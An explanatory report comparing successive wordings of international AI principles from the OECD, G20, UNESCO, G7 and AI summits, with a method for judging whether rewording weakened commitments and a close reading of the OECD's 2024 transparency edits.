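# How International AI Principles Were Reworded, and What the Changes Did

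## Which texts restate the shared AI principles, and how are they related?

International AI principles are short texts in which governments jointly set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based forum of mostly rich democracies, issued the first set in May 2019. The G20, UNESCO, the G7 and a series of AI summits have since issued texts on much the same themes, including safety, transparency, accountability and human oversight. A restatement is a later text that repeats, adapts or replaces principles from an earlier one. None of these texts is a treaty and no court enforces them, so what governments promised depends a good deal on the exact wording, which has changed over time.

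### From Paris to New Delhi

The OECD began with a group of more than fifty experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of officials turned their work into a draft, and ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May. Section 2 of the text holds five recommendations on national policy, such as funding research and preparing workers for change. Section 1 holds the five "values-based principles" to which later texts keep returning. Many of their sentences concern "AI actors", the OECD's term for anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. In outline, and under their 2019 headings:

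- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet.
- Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should build in safeguards to that end.
- Transparency and explainability: AI actors should tell people enough to know when they are dealing with an AI system, to understand its results and to challenge results that harm them.
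- Robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly throughout their lives, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, without unreasonable safety risk.
- Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other principles, according to their role.

Throughout this family of texts, duties often fall on parties that did not sign them. Governments signed the Recommendation, but the duty-bearer in most of Section 1 (the person, company or government that a clause says should act) is the AI actor, often a company that signed nothing. As a result, according to the law firm White & Case, principles from the OECD, the UN and the G7 "impose no legal obligations on businesses".

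The number of adherents to the OECD text, meaning governments that have formally signed up whether or not they are OECD members, has grown since 2019. There were 42 on the first day, according to the OECD announcement in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019): the 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46, as the OECD (2024) reported to its own Council. Colombia and Costa Rica had become members by then, and Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had signed up as non-members. The European Union brought the total to 47 in May 2024, according to the OECD's (2024) announcement of the revised principles. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in January 2026, but that figure looks out of date. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation*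 (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-members, which makes the total 48 if the ten include the EU.

The G20 followed within three weeks. Its trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, and the G20 (2019) statement from that meeting includes an annex of "G20 AI Principles" "drawn from the OECD Recommendation". Later that month, the G20 leaders in Osaka gave the annex part of one paragraph, in which they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". The OECD's 2024 report to its Council describes the leaders as "endorsing" the principles, a stronger verb than "welcome". Through the annex, six G20 countries that had not signed the OECD text at that point accepted something very close to it: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

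UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took two years to produce its text. Its General Conference commissioned the text in November 2019, and experts nominated by governments negotiated it in April and June 2021. 102 member states took part in those sessions, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The conference adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021 by acclamation, without a vote, so the usual figure of 193 countries counts UNESCO's members, not signatures. The United States was not a member at the time.

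In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima Process in response to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. At the end of October, G7 leaders issued a set of International Guiding Principles and an International Code of Conduct. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, both titles end "for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems". Days later, the first AI safety summit, held by the British government at Bletchley Park, produced the Bletchley Declaration. On 8 November, the OECD replaced its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative systems.

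The OECD revised the principles on 3 May 2024. The summits continued in Seoul that month, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced its own declaration or statement, endorsed by a different group of governments.

| Text | Who adopted it | How many governments | Whom it addresses | Legal status | Follow-up mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation (May 2019; revised November 2023 and May 2024) | OECD Council; non-members may join | 42 at adoption; 47 adherents, including the EU, in May 2024 | Adherents and all AI actors | Non-binding Recommendation | Committee report to the Council within five years of the revision, then at least every ten; policy survey twice a year |
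| G20 AI Principles (June 2019) | G20 ministers; leaders "welcomed" them | 19 countries and the EU | Governments and AI actors, as in the OECD text | Annex to a ministerial statement, expressly non-binding | No reporting duty; voluntary sharing of policies |
| UNESCO Recommendation (November 2021) | UNESCO General Conference | 193 member states | Member states, with guidance for all AI actors | Non-binding Recommendation, for states to apply "on a voluntary basis" | A part on monitoring and evaluation; a readiness assessment method since 2023 |
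| Hiroshima Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct (October 2023) | G7 leaders | 7 countries and the EU | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Voluntary | Voluntary reports by developers since February 2025 |
| Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summit texts (2023 to 2026) | Governments that chose to endorse each one | Differs from summit to summit | Mainly the endorsing governments | Non-binding political declarations | Chiefly the next summit |

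### What soft law commits a government to

Every text in the table is soft law, meaning agreed international rules that carry political weight but are not legally binding. In its annual update on standard-setting, the OECD (2025) counted about 270 of its own instruments in force, the vast majority of them non-binding. Its legal directorate credits their high rate of implementation to consensus, evidence and periodic review. The OECD is assessing its own work here, but the explanation is plausible enough, since a government that helped draft the wording and expects a review has some reason to act.

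Unlike an OECD Decision, which binds every member that does not abstain, a Recommendation is not binding, but adherents make a political commitment that the others expect them to act on. In the 2020 printing of the AI Recommendation, the OECD's standard description at the back said that Recommendations had "great moral force" and that adherents were expected to "do their utmost to fully implement" them. It added that members who did not intend to do so usually abstain. In the current printing, the OECD expects adherents to "do their best to implement" the principles, and it no longer mentions moral force or abstaining. This wording describes Recommendations in general, and the change did not come from an amendment to the AI principles. Still, a reader in 2020 had slightly better grounds than a reader today for treating a government's signature as a statement of intent.

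UNESCO's Recommendation, like the OECD's, comes from the governing body of a standing organisation and followed a formal mandate and a negotiation. UNESCO's member states agreed to apply it voluntarily, but by "whatever legislative or other measures may be required", which is a fairly demanding commitment. The main procedural difference is that OECD adherents are listed by name, while UNESCO's members adopted their text as a body.

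Governments agree on a ministerial statement or a summit declaration at a single meeting. The G20 has no permanent secretariat and its presidency passes to another country each year, so no office is responsible for checking five years later what members did. The G20 ministers gave AI four paragraphs in a long statement that also covered data flows, smart cities and farm subsidies. The closest category in the OECD's own scheme is the "substantive outcome document", which individual governments adopt at a ministerial or similar meeting and which usually sets out general principles or long-term goals.

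The two kinds differ most in practice in their follow-up, meaning any reporting, review or monitoring that a text sets up. Twice a year, the OECD invites officials in 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies through a structured survey. By January 2024, its database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the 46 adherents and the EU. Governments report their own initiatives, so the total is a better measure of activity than of compliance. UNESCO has a Readiness Assessment Methodology, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates to 2023. Under the Hiroshima Process, companies report through a framework that the OECD describes as voluntary.

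In *Evolving with innovation*, contributors to the OECD's own blog defend the principles' lack of legal force, arguing that it lets each government adapt them to national conditions at a manageable pace. From outside, however, adaptation and neglect can be hard to tell apart. Binding law takes longer. The OECD adopted its principles eight months after its experts first met. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024, but Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Council's parliamentary assembly, was still urging governments to ratify it so that it could enter into force. The Dutch government's treaty database records the EU's ratification in May 2026 but lists none for Canada or Japan, which signed in February 2025.

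### Copies, fresh drafts and texts of another kind

Sharing themes is not the same as sharing wording, and the texts stand in quite different relations to the OECD original.

The G20 (2019) annex copies the OECD's two sections, its ten headings and their numbering, and nearly all of its sentences, and acknowledges the source in a footnote. The two texts differ only where words in the OECD version were added, cut or replaced. These changes fit the term textual drift, the accumulated change in wording as principles pass from one text to the next, because the starting point is fixed and each departure from it is visible. The OECD's 2023 and 2024 revisions can also be compared line by line, with the advantage that the same organisation wrote both versions.

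UNESCO's negotiators covered fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, but they wrote their own text instead of starting from the OECD's sentences. The OECD defines an AI system in a couple of sentences. UNESCO's drafters declined to give a single definition, arguing that it would have to change with the technology, and instead described the ethically relevant features of AI systems at length. They counted end-users, researchers and universities among AI actors, and included trade, financing and disassembly in an AI system's life cycle. The preamble cites more than a dozen UN and UNESCO instruments by name but mentions the work of other intergovernmental bodies only collectively. A UNESCO clause that is weaker than its OECD counterpart is therefore not necessarily a weakened version of it. "Drift" is a safer word for the changes between UNESCO's own successive drafts.

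In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) complain that frameworks such as the OECD's are gaining momentum without most of the economically marginalized countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The list of adherents supports their complaint, since it included only eight non-members of the OECD at the end of 2023. UNESCO's process was much wider, although slightly under half of its members were absent from the sessions that settled the text.

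The Hiroshima documents have a narrower audience than the OECD principles. The G7 wrote them for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, while the OECD's "AI actors" also include the hospitals, employers and public offices that use AI. The summit series started with the safety of the most capable models and widened its agenda later. There are links to the OECD, whose principles fed into the Hiroshima framework, but the documents do not share a common text. If an OECD phrase is missing from the Code of Conduct, the G7 may have rejected it, or it may have had no place in a document for developers, so the omission alone does not show drift. The summit declarations compare better with one another than with the OECD text, although the list of endorsing governments changes along with the words.

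Other international work has also influenced the OECD's wording since 2019. When the OECD rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023, it replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones and gave "alignment with other international processes" as one reason.

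## How can one tell whether a rewording weakened a commitment?

The amount of changed text is a poor guide to whether a commitment was weakened. The OECD's switch from "real" to "physical" environments did not reduce anyone's protection, but an equally small edit can remove a good deal of it, and a long rewrite can leave a duty unchanged. A fairer method is to compare the same five features in the old and new versions of each operative clause, meaning the part of a text that sets out what someone should do. Preambles matter less because they only give reasons, and a government can recognise that AI threatens privacy without undertaking to do anything about it.

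### Five features of a clause

| Feature | What to look for | A change that usually weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | Who has to act | "AI actors should ensure" becomes "mechanisms should be in place", which names nobody |
| Verb | How firmly the clause asks, from "must" through "should" and "should consider" down to "takes note" | "Should provide" becomes "should consider providing" |
| Scope | Which systems, people, harms and stages the clause covers | "People affected" becomes "people adversely affected" |
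| Qualifiers | Phrases that limit a commitment, such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible" | A new condition, above all one that the duty-bearer gets to interpret |
| Follow-up mechanism | Who checks, how often, and who sees the result | A yearly report becomes an occasional one |

None of the ten OECD principles uses "must" or "shall", so the difference that matters is between "should" and "should consider". Governments "should" review their regulatory frameworks, for example, but only "should consider" long-term public investment in AI research. The verb alone is not enough to judge by, because the OECD asks for the review only "as appropriate", and a loose qualifier can remove most of the commitment that a firm verb expresses.

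Each feature gets a grade of stronger, weaker, unchanged or mixed. The grades are not combined into a total, because that would require an arbitrary decision about how much extra scope makes up for a softer verb.

It also helps to search the whole new version before concluding that a clause was deleted. In 2024 the OECD moved its clause on traceability (keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that others can later examine a system's outputs) from the safety principle to the accountability principle. Anyone who compared only the two versions of the safety principle would think the clause had been deleted.

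### Obligation, precision and delegation

Most of these features have a counterpart in legalization theory. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defines legalization by three characteristics of rules. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds those who made it. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority governments have given third parties, such as courts or international bodies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each can be high while the others are low. For example, the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing, while the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

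Abbott and colleagues propose a six-step scale of obligation, with recommendations and guidelines fifth and texts that expressly disclaim any legal intent last. The OECD Recommendation is therefore one step from the bottom and the "non-binding" G20 principles are at the bottom, and changing "should" to "should consider" would move neither. The five features can distinguish between wordings at that end of the scale. Verbs and conditions affect the strength of the obligation, which here is political rather than legal. A named duty-bearer and the absence of vague qualifiers make a clause more precise, and follow-up is a mild form of delegation.

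Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave scope out of their concept of legalization. They treat a rule's content and stringency as separate from how legalized it is, so a non-binding declaration could match a treaty word for word and still count as much less legalized. Anyone who wants to know whether a commitment shrank therefore has to consider scope as well.

The theory is most useful for analyzing qualifiers. Abbott and colleagues list several ways in which negotiators soften even binding treaties. One is to make an obligation contingent, as in the UN climate convention, which requires countries to act on greenhouse gases but only after considering their own "development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". Another is to use a verb that requires only effort, as when members of the International Monetary Fund must merely "endeavor" to follow certain policies. AI principles are full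 of similar qualifiers, such as "appropriate to the context". In a domestic legal system, a court would eventually decide what such a phrase means. Abbott and colleagues point out that where no court or agency has that job, the actors a vague rule is supposed to govern are usually the ones who interpret it. For much of the OECD text, that means the company that built or runs the AI system.

More detailed wording is not always more constraining, however. In an example that Abbott and colleagues borrow from the legal scholar Fred Schauer, a driver who normally goes 50 miles an hour may slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but not for one setting a limit of 55. Precise wording can also define exceptions and loopholes.

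A weaker clause does not necessarily lead to weaker behaviour. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, asked whether governments follow firm and flexible wording alike or concentrate on the firm parts. The question is hard to test because states tend to reserve flexible language for controversial provisions. If governments then neglect a loosely worded clause, the cause may be the controversy that led to the loose wording, rather than the wording itself. A grade on the five features therefore describes only the text, and judging what governments do with it requires separate evidence.

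### What a similarity score can detect

Software can compare far more text than a person can, and three measures are common. Word-level edit distance is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Cosine similarity counts how often each word occurs in each text, then treats the two lists of counts as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. It does this by multiplying the two counts for each word, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no words in common. The third measure applies the same calculation to embeddings, which are long lists of numbers produced by a language model trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings.

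Take the invented sentence "AI actors should explain decisions to the people affected". It has nine different words, each used once, so its arrow has a length of √9, or 3. Adding "where feasible" gives eleven words and a length of √11, or about 3.32. The sentences share nine words, so the cosine is 9 ÷ (3 × 3.32), or 0.90. The same arithmetic for two other rewordings gives this:

| New wording | Words changed | Cosine of word counts | Effect on the duty |
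|---|---|---|---|
| AI actors should not explain decisions to the people affected | 1 | 0.95 | Reversed |
| AI actors should, where feasible, explain decisions to the people affected | 2 | 0.90 | Now conditional |
| People affected by a decision should receive an explanation from the AI actors | 11 | 0.55 | Much the same |

Both measures rank the three in exactly the wrong order. Embeddings should handle the paraphrase in the last row better, since they are meant to recognise paraphrase, but they have trouble with the other two rows.

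The OECD's 2024 revision contains a real pair of this kind. The drafters rewrote the opening of the definition of an AI system's lifecycle, replacing four phases, one of them subdivided, with a plain list of seven. In its report to the Council, the OECD called the new version "substantively the same but clearer". That is nearly right, but the list now includes retiring a system as a separate phase, so duties that apply throughout the lifecycle reach slightly further. The drafters also added "where feasible and useful" to the transparency principle, which put a condition on a duty to explain. Measured by edit distance, the change to the definition would be far larger.

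Researchers have mostly used these measures to find copying, and they work well for that. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) compared 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators. They split each bill into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and scored pairs of sentences by the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. They counted a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80% or more. Twelve bills met this threshold for a civil rights group's template, nine for one that the software company Workday reportedly wrote, and four for one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, so at most 25 of the 1,804 bills were highly similar to any template. *Patterns of Textual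 Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, which covers more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025, also found that copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions.

The method works well for finding where text was dropped. When Pham and colleagues compared the civil rights template with the AI Civil Rights Act introduced in Congress in 2024, the sentences matched almost one for one until the template's title on data security, which had no counterpart in the bill. The method cannot show which text borrowed from the other. The civil rights group released its template in December 2023, yet four bills from 2023 met the criteria for a match, so some of the shared wording may have come from the bills or from an older source behind both. The results also depend on the threshold for a match. A Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to the Workday template fell just outside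 the researchers' criteria.

Embeddings can show that two passages share a subject, but they may not show whether one weakens a commitment in the other. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, cut 91 policies, most of them American, into 1,854 overlapping passages and compared each passage with 31 descriptions of policy aims, such as cybersecurity or export controls. They then tried the method on 883 more documents. It sorted policies by subject fairly well, with 73 of the 91 scoring highest in the category the researchers had assigned them. But most similarity scores fell between 40 and 65 out of 100, partly because embedding models tend to produce scores within a narrow range. The researchers warn that the scores measure "semantic topical presence rather than legal operative force". A passage that requires human oversight and a passage that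 exempts companies from it could score about the same.

The same confusion arises with single words. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) used word vectors, a simpler forerunner of today's embeddings, to link 27 early sets of AI principles by topic. The word "race" appeared both in warnings about an arms race and in a clause about racial bias. *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?* (2026), a study of AI policies at universities and business schools, calculates embedding similarity and then, sensibly, examines how restrictive the verbs are in a separate step.

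Treaties offer a further reason not to read too much into matching text. Waibel observes in *A Theory of Boilerplate in International Agreements* that states reuse language that has held up over time, and little is known about how such stock phrases work in international law. A phrase repeated from one AI declaration to the next may show firm agreement, or only that nobody wanted to renegotiate it.

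Human readers make mistakes as well. For *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) had two researchers independently code 36 guidance documents for schools. The two agreed on 86.3% of their answers, even though most of the questions asked only whether a document addressed a topic, which is simpler than anything in the five-feature test. The team then used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check the codes. It flagged 145 of 1,080, and on review the researchers accepted its answer in 60 of those cases. A language model is evidently useful as a second reader, but riskier as the only one. When Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models the same scoring guide, Gemini 3 Pro rated the AI provisions of an American defence act at 71 out of 100 for national security, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rated them at 39. Newer models may agree more closely, but someone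 still has to check their answers against the clause.

### OECD principle 1.3, before and after

The OECD's principle on transparency and explainability makes a good trial for the test, because the 2024 edits to it are short and people can reasonably disagree about them. In both versions AI actors "should provide meaningful information", "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art, for four purposes:

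| Purpose | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | "To foster a general understanding of AI systems" | Adds "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| Awareness | To make people aware that they are dealing with AI, including at work | Unchanged |
| Understanding a result | To enable people affected "to understand the outcome" | "Where feasible and useful", to provide "plain and easy-to-understand information" on data sources, "factors, processes and/or logic", so that people affected can "understand the output" |
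| Challenging a result | To enable people adversely affected to challenge the outcome "based on plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and the logic behind it | To provide information that enables people adversely affected to "challenge its output" |

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications and turns someone down. Under the 2019 wording, the bank should give that person a plain explanation of the factors and logic behind the decision, as the basis for challenging it. Under the 2024 wording, the bank should give that explanation where feasible and useful, and its stated purpose is to help the person understand the decision. The bank should also provide the information the person needs to challenge it.

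Neither the duty-bearer nor the verb has changed, since both versions say what AI actors should provide. The last two clauses now include the words "to provide", but these only repeat the verb from the opening sentence.

The rewording widened the commitment's scope in some places and narrowed it in others. The plain explanation used to be for people who had suffered from a result, and it is now for everyone the system affects. It also covers data sources and processes, and the drafters added "content" to the kinds of result it explains, which brings in generative AI. But the clause on challenging a result no longer describes what the information should contain. The change from "outcome" to "output" may narrow that clause further, because a refused loan is an outcome in the ordinary sense, while the system's output could be just a credit score. However, the OECD's definition of an AI system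 already uses the word "outputs" and counts decisions among them, so the drafters may only have been making the wording consistent.

The new version is weaker in how it qualifies the commitment. The opening phrases about context and the state of the art already limited all four purposes, and "where feasible and useful" adds a second limit to the most specific of them. The drafters did not say who decides what is feasible, or to whom the information must be useful. "And/or" also loosens the commitment, though less, since it lets an AI actor describe the factors and leave out the logic.

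Neither version provides for follow-up on this principle specifically. In the 2019 text, the OECD told one of its committees to "monitor" implementation of the whole Recommendation and to report within five years and "regularly thereafter". In 2024 it replaced "regularly" with "at least every ten years" and dropped the word "monitor" from that instruction. The new interval is more precise but not obviously more demanding. "Weaker" seems the fairer grade, although it is a close call.

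The OECD describes the edits to principle 1.3 as clarification. Its 2024 report to the Council recommended spelling out what AI actors owe to the public in general, to people a system affects and to people it harms, and the new wording separates the three. There is a decent case for the edits. People usually have to understand a result before they can tell whether they have grounds to object, so it makes sense to attach the plain explanation to understanding. The old clause on understanding did not indicate what the information should contain. The drafters also left "where feasible and useful" out of the clause on challenge, so if only a plain explanation would enable someone to contest a decision, the AI actor should still provide one. And for some large models, nobody can yet explain the logic plainly, so the 2019 wording arguably committed companies to more than they could deliver.

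The edit arguably weakened the principle for the person refused a loan. Under the 2019 clause, that person could ask for the factors and the logic behind the decision, in plain language. The 2024 clause on challenge mentions neither, so a bank could send a reference number and the address of its complaints office and argue that this information enables a challenge. The 2024 text still calls for the fuller explanation, but only under a condition that the bank interprets for itself.

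The reworded clause is fuller for people who want to know how an AI system reached a result, at least where the condition does not restrict it, but vaguer for people who want to contest a harmful result. The loss looks more serious than the gain, because companies have the most reason to withhold information when someone contests a result.

### When the summary has it backwards

In the background note to the current text, the OECD lists the edit as "clarifying the information AI actors should provide" and does not mention the new condition, so someone who relied on summaries would have missed it.

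A published comparison can report a change backwards. In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) described the changes for Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, on the day the OECD adopted them. They write that the call for plain information "now relates to challenging, rather than understanding, AI outcomes", but the call actually moved from challenging to understanding. They also report a general shift in terminology from "output" to "outcome", when the OECD changed "outcome" to "output". A reader relying on the comparison would conclude that the OECD had strengthened the clause on challenge. The errors are easy to miss because Giardini and Fritz are right about much else, including the move of traceability and risk management to the accountability principle.

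Two copies confirm the earlier wording of principle 1.3. The human rights group Equipo Nizkor reposted the OECD (2023) text as it stood after the November 2023 revision, which had left the principle unchanged. The OECD also quoted the old principle in full in its report to the Council, nine days before adopting the new one. In both copies, the reference to plain information is part of the clause on challenge, and the word used is "outcome".

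## What did the G20 change when it took over the OECD text?

The G20 kept the OECD's five principles unchanged but changed almost everything around them. The two adoptions were only eighteen days apart, which left little time to renegotiate sentences. But the ministers who met in Tsukuba in June 2019 did decide how strongly to endorse each part of the text, and they were much more cautious than the OECD had been.

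### The same words in the same order

Principles 1.1 to 1.5 of the G20 annex match the OECD text word for word, apart from American spellings ("centered", "recognized", "labor") and a few semicolons where the OECD has commas. Section 2, twelve paragraphs of advice to governments, also matches except for spelling and hyphens, such as "programs" for "programmes". The copy of the annex in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, mistakenly omits the hyphen in "cross-sectoral", but the Japanese foreign ministry's version has it.

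All five principles are therefore unchanged under the five-feature test. A similarity score for these passages would be close to 1 and would not reflect any of the changes described below.

The annex still has its 2019 wording and does not include the OECD's 2024 revision. G20 governments that also adhere to the OECD text therefore endorse two versions of the transparency principle.

### What the G20 left out

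| Part of the OECD text | What the G20 did with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, which mentions AI's "implications for democracy and human rights" | Dropped it. The ministers' own paragraphs on AI mention jobs, privacy, security, ethics and digital divides | Slight |
| Definitions of five terms, including "AI actors" | Dropped them but kept using the terms | Scope open to argument |
| Adherents should "promote and implement" the principles | The G20 "supports" them | Weaker verb |
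| Call on all AI actors to do the same, according to their roles | Dropped it, though most principles still begin with what AI actors should do | Slightly weaker |
| Reminder that the principles are complementary and form a whole | Dropped it | Easier to cite one principle and ignore the rest |
| Adherents should implement Section 2, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms | The G20 "takes note of" Section 2, and ministers give special attention to developing countries and underrepresented populations | Much weaker verb, and a different priority |
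| Invitations to publicise the text and to non-adherents to join | Dropped them | None for the principles |
| Instructions to a committee to write guidance, run a forum, monitor implementation and report within five years | Dropped them. Members may share policies through a G20 repository | No follow-up mechanism |

The missing definitions matter because they leave unclear who counts as an AI actor. Under the OECD's definition, a police force that runs a face recognition system is an AI actor and should respect human rights when it does so. The annex doesn't rule out that reading, but a government could argue that "AI actors" means only the companies that build the technology. A reader could reasonably follow the annex's footnote back to the OECD text for the definitions, but the G20 never adopted them.

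The G20 may have left out the reporting duty simply because it has no standing committee to instruct. Ministers could still have asked the next presidency or the OECD for a progress report. *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, a page of relevant passages collected by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), shows that leaders instead took note of "Examples of National Policies to Advance the G20 AI Principles" in 2020. In 2021 they welcomed another set of examples, on helping small firms adopt AI. Such collections can give officials ideas, but they are poor evidence of compliance because countries don't submit examples of principles they ignored.

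Thirteen of the nineteen G20 countries had signed the OECD text in Paris, and the G20's changes did not release them from what they had promised there. The lighter terms matter for the other six, which had previously promised nothing.

### Supporting and taking note

Governments that "take note of" a text acknowledge it without expressing the approval that "support" would convey. Diplomats often choose the phrase when at least one government will not approve a passage that others want to keep.

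The G20 (2019) leaders' declaration from Osaka, issued three weeks after Tsukuba, uses a range of such verbs, from stronger to weaker. Leaders "endorse" principles on infrastructure investment and on protecting whistleblowers, "welcome" the AI Principles, and "take note of" efforts to join the OECD's convention against bribery. They also call the AI Principles "non-binding", but don't use that label for the infrastructure or whistleblower principles, which are no more binding. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) nonetheless told its readers that the leaders had endorsed the AI Principles, and the OECD later made the same mistake in its report to its Council.

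In the annex, the G20 governments used a weaker verb for their own duties than for those of others. Section 1, which got the firmer verb, is addressed to stakeholders and AI actors, many of them companies. Section 2 got the weaker one, and each of its twelve paragraphs begins with "Governments". The G20 only noted, for example, a fair transition for workers displaced by AI and a review of regulation. It also only noted a request to gather evidence "to assess progress in the implementation of these principles", the closest the annex comes to follow-up. In the body of their statement, the G20 ministers softened Section 2 further, describing it as "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

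The split may also have less cynical explanations. Section 2 asks governments to work together "in the OECD", which is awkward for countries that do not belong to it, and it covers budgets, labour policy and regulation, where governments want to keep their freedom to decide. The ministers gave no reason for the split. Whatever the motive, Section 2 gives citizens of G20 countries less to hold their governments to than the identical wording suggests.

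### What China and Russia accepted

In the G20 annex, China, Russia and the four other G20 countries that had not signed the OECD text accepted that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". The principle lists examples of these values, including privacy, non-discrimination and "internationally recognized labor rights". The G20 kept the OECD wording of this principle in full, although negotiators usually have to give up some wording to bring in new governments.

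Some observers treat this as a real extension of the principles. CAIDP commended the G20 for adopting them. Before the 2023 summit, it asked leaders to implement them and demanded "red lines" against mass surveillance and social scoring. ITUC called the annex "an important outcome to track". Stan (2026) argues more generally in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the G20 cannot compel anybody, but governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. Saudi Arabia signed the OECD text itself in June 2025, which fits this view, although this was six years after the G20 adopted the principles and many other things could have led to it.

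The sceptical view is that a government could accept the human rights wording without changing anything, since the principle is addressed to AI actors, the annex does not define them, and nobody was going to check. The existing monitoring supports this view. In its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024), the G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that tracks summit promises, graded members on a pledge to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". All twenty members it assessed, including Canada and Russia, received full marks. That may reflect success, but a promise to hold discussions is very hard to break. In its list of individual commitments made in Osaka, the group records the "human-centered approach to AI" as a commitment but puts the welcome for the AI Principles in square brackets, apparently as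 context.

The sceptics have the stronger case on whether the annex changed governments' conduct. Their evidence is incomplete, because the perfect score was for a promise to talk and not for respecting human rights, but the other side has no evidence that conduct changed. The annex did give critics a sentence they could quote to governments that had accepted it. That has some value only as long as governments keep reaffirming the sentence, and their support for it rose and then fell over the next seven years.

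### From Osaka to Chapel Hill

The table covers the AI passages in G20 leaders' declarations, plus a ministers' statement from September 2026. The entries for 2020 to 2022 rely on the passages that CAIDP reproduces, and the 2024 entry relies on a summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*.

| Text | On the 2019 principles | Wording that sets the balance |
|---|---|---|
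| Osaka, 2019 | "welcome" | A "human-centered approach"; regulation that is "agile, flexible" |
| Riyadh, 2020 | Takes note of national examples | "advance innovation and a human-centered approach" |
| Rome, 2021 | "will advance the implementation" | The "specific needs" of small firms and start-ups |
| Bali, 2022 | Not mentioned | A digital paragraph that does not name AI |
| New Delhi, 2023 | "Reaffirm our commitment" | "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach"; "appropriate human oversight" |
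| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Not covered in the summary | A pro-innovation approach that upholds human rights; a role for the UN; concerns of workers |
| Johannesburg, 2025 | "reaffirm" | "appropriate human oversight"; a role for the UN; computing power for Africa |
| Chapel Hill, 2026 (ministers) | "acknowledge" | "preserve national sovereignty"; new rules only where existing ones fall short |

Stal writes in *AI and the G20* that the summits in Riyadh, Rome and Bali brought no groundbreaking changes. That is fair about the content, but it overlooks the wording in Rome, where leaders promised to "advance the implementation" of the principles. Neither Osaka nor Riyadh had gone that far, and New Delhi went back to reaffirming them. Stal also mentions that India and South Africa boycotted "the framework" launched in Osaka, but that was a separate initiative on data flows, and both countries accepted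 the AI Principles.

The G20 leaders' declaration from New Delhi was the first of these texts to give AI a substantial passage of its own. It lists eleven matters that "must be addressed", including human rights, accountability, regulation, safety and "appropriate human oversight". The oversight phrase was new. The closest wording in the 2019 annex is "capacity for human determination", which appears only as an example of a safeguard. "Must" is also a stronger verb than any in the OECD principles. But the leaders did not say who must address these matters, and a government could claim to have addressed human oversight merely by discussing it. The leaders also promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach", which governments can accept whether they want AI laws ("regulatory") or not ("governance").

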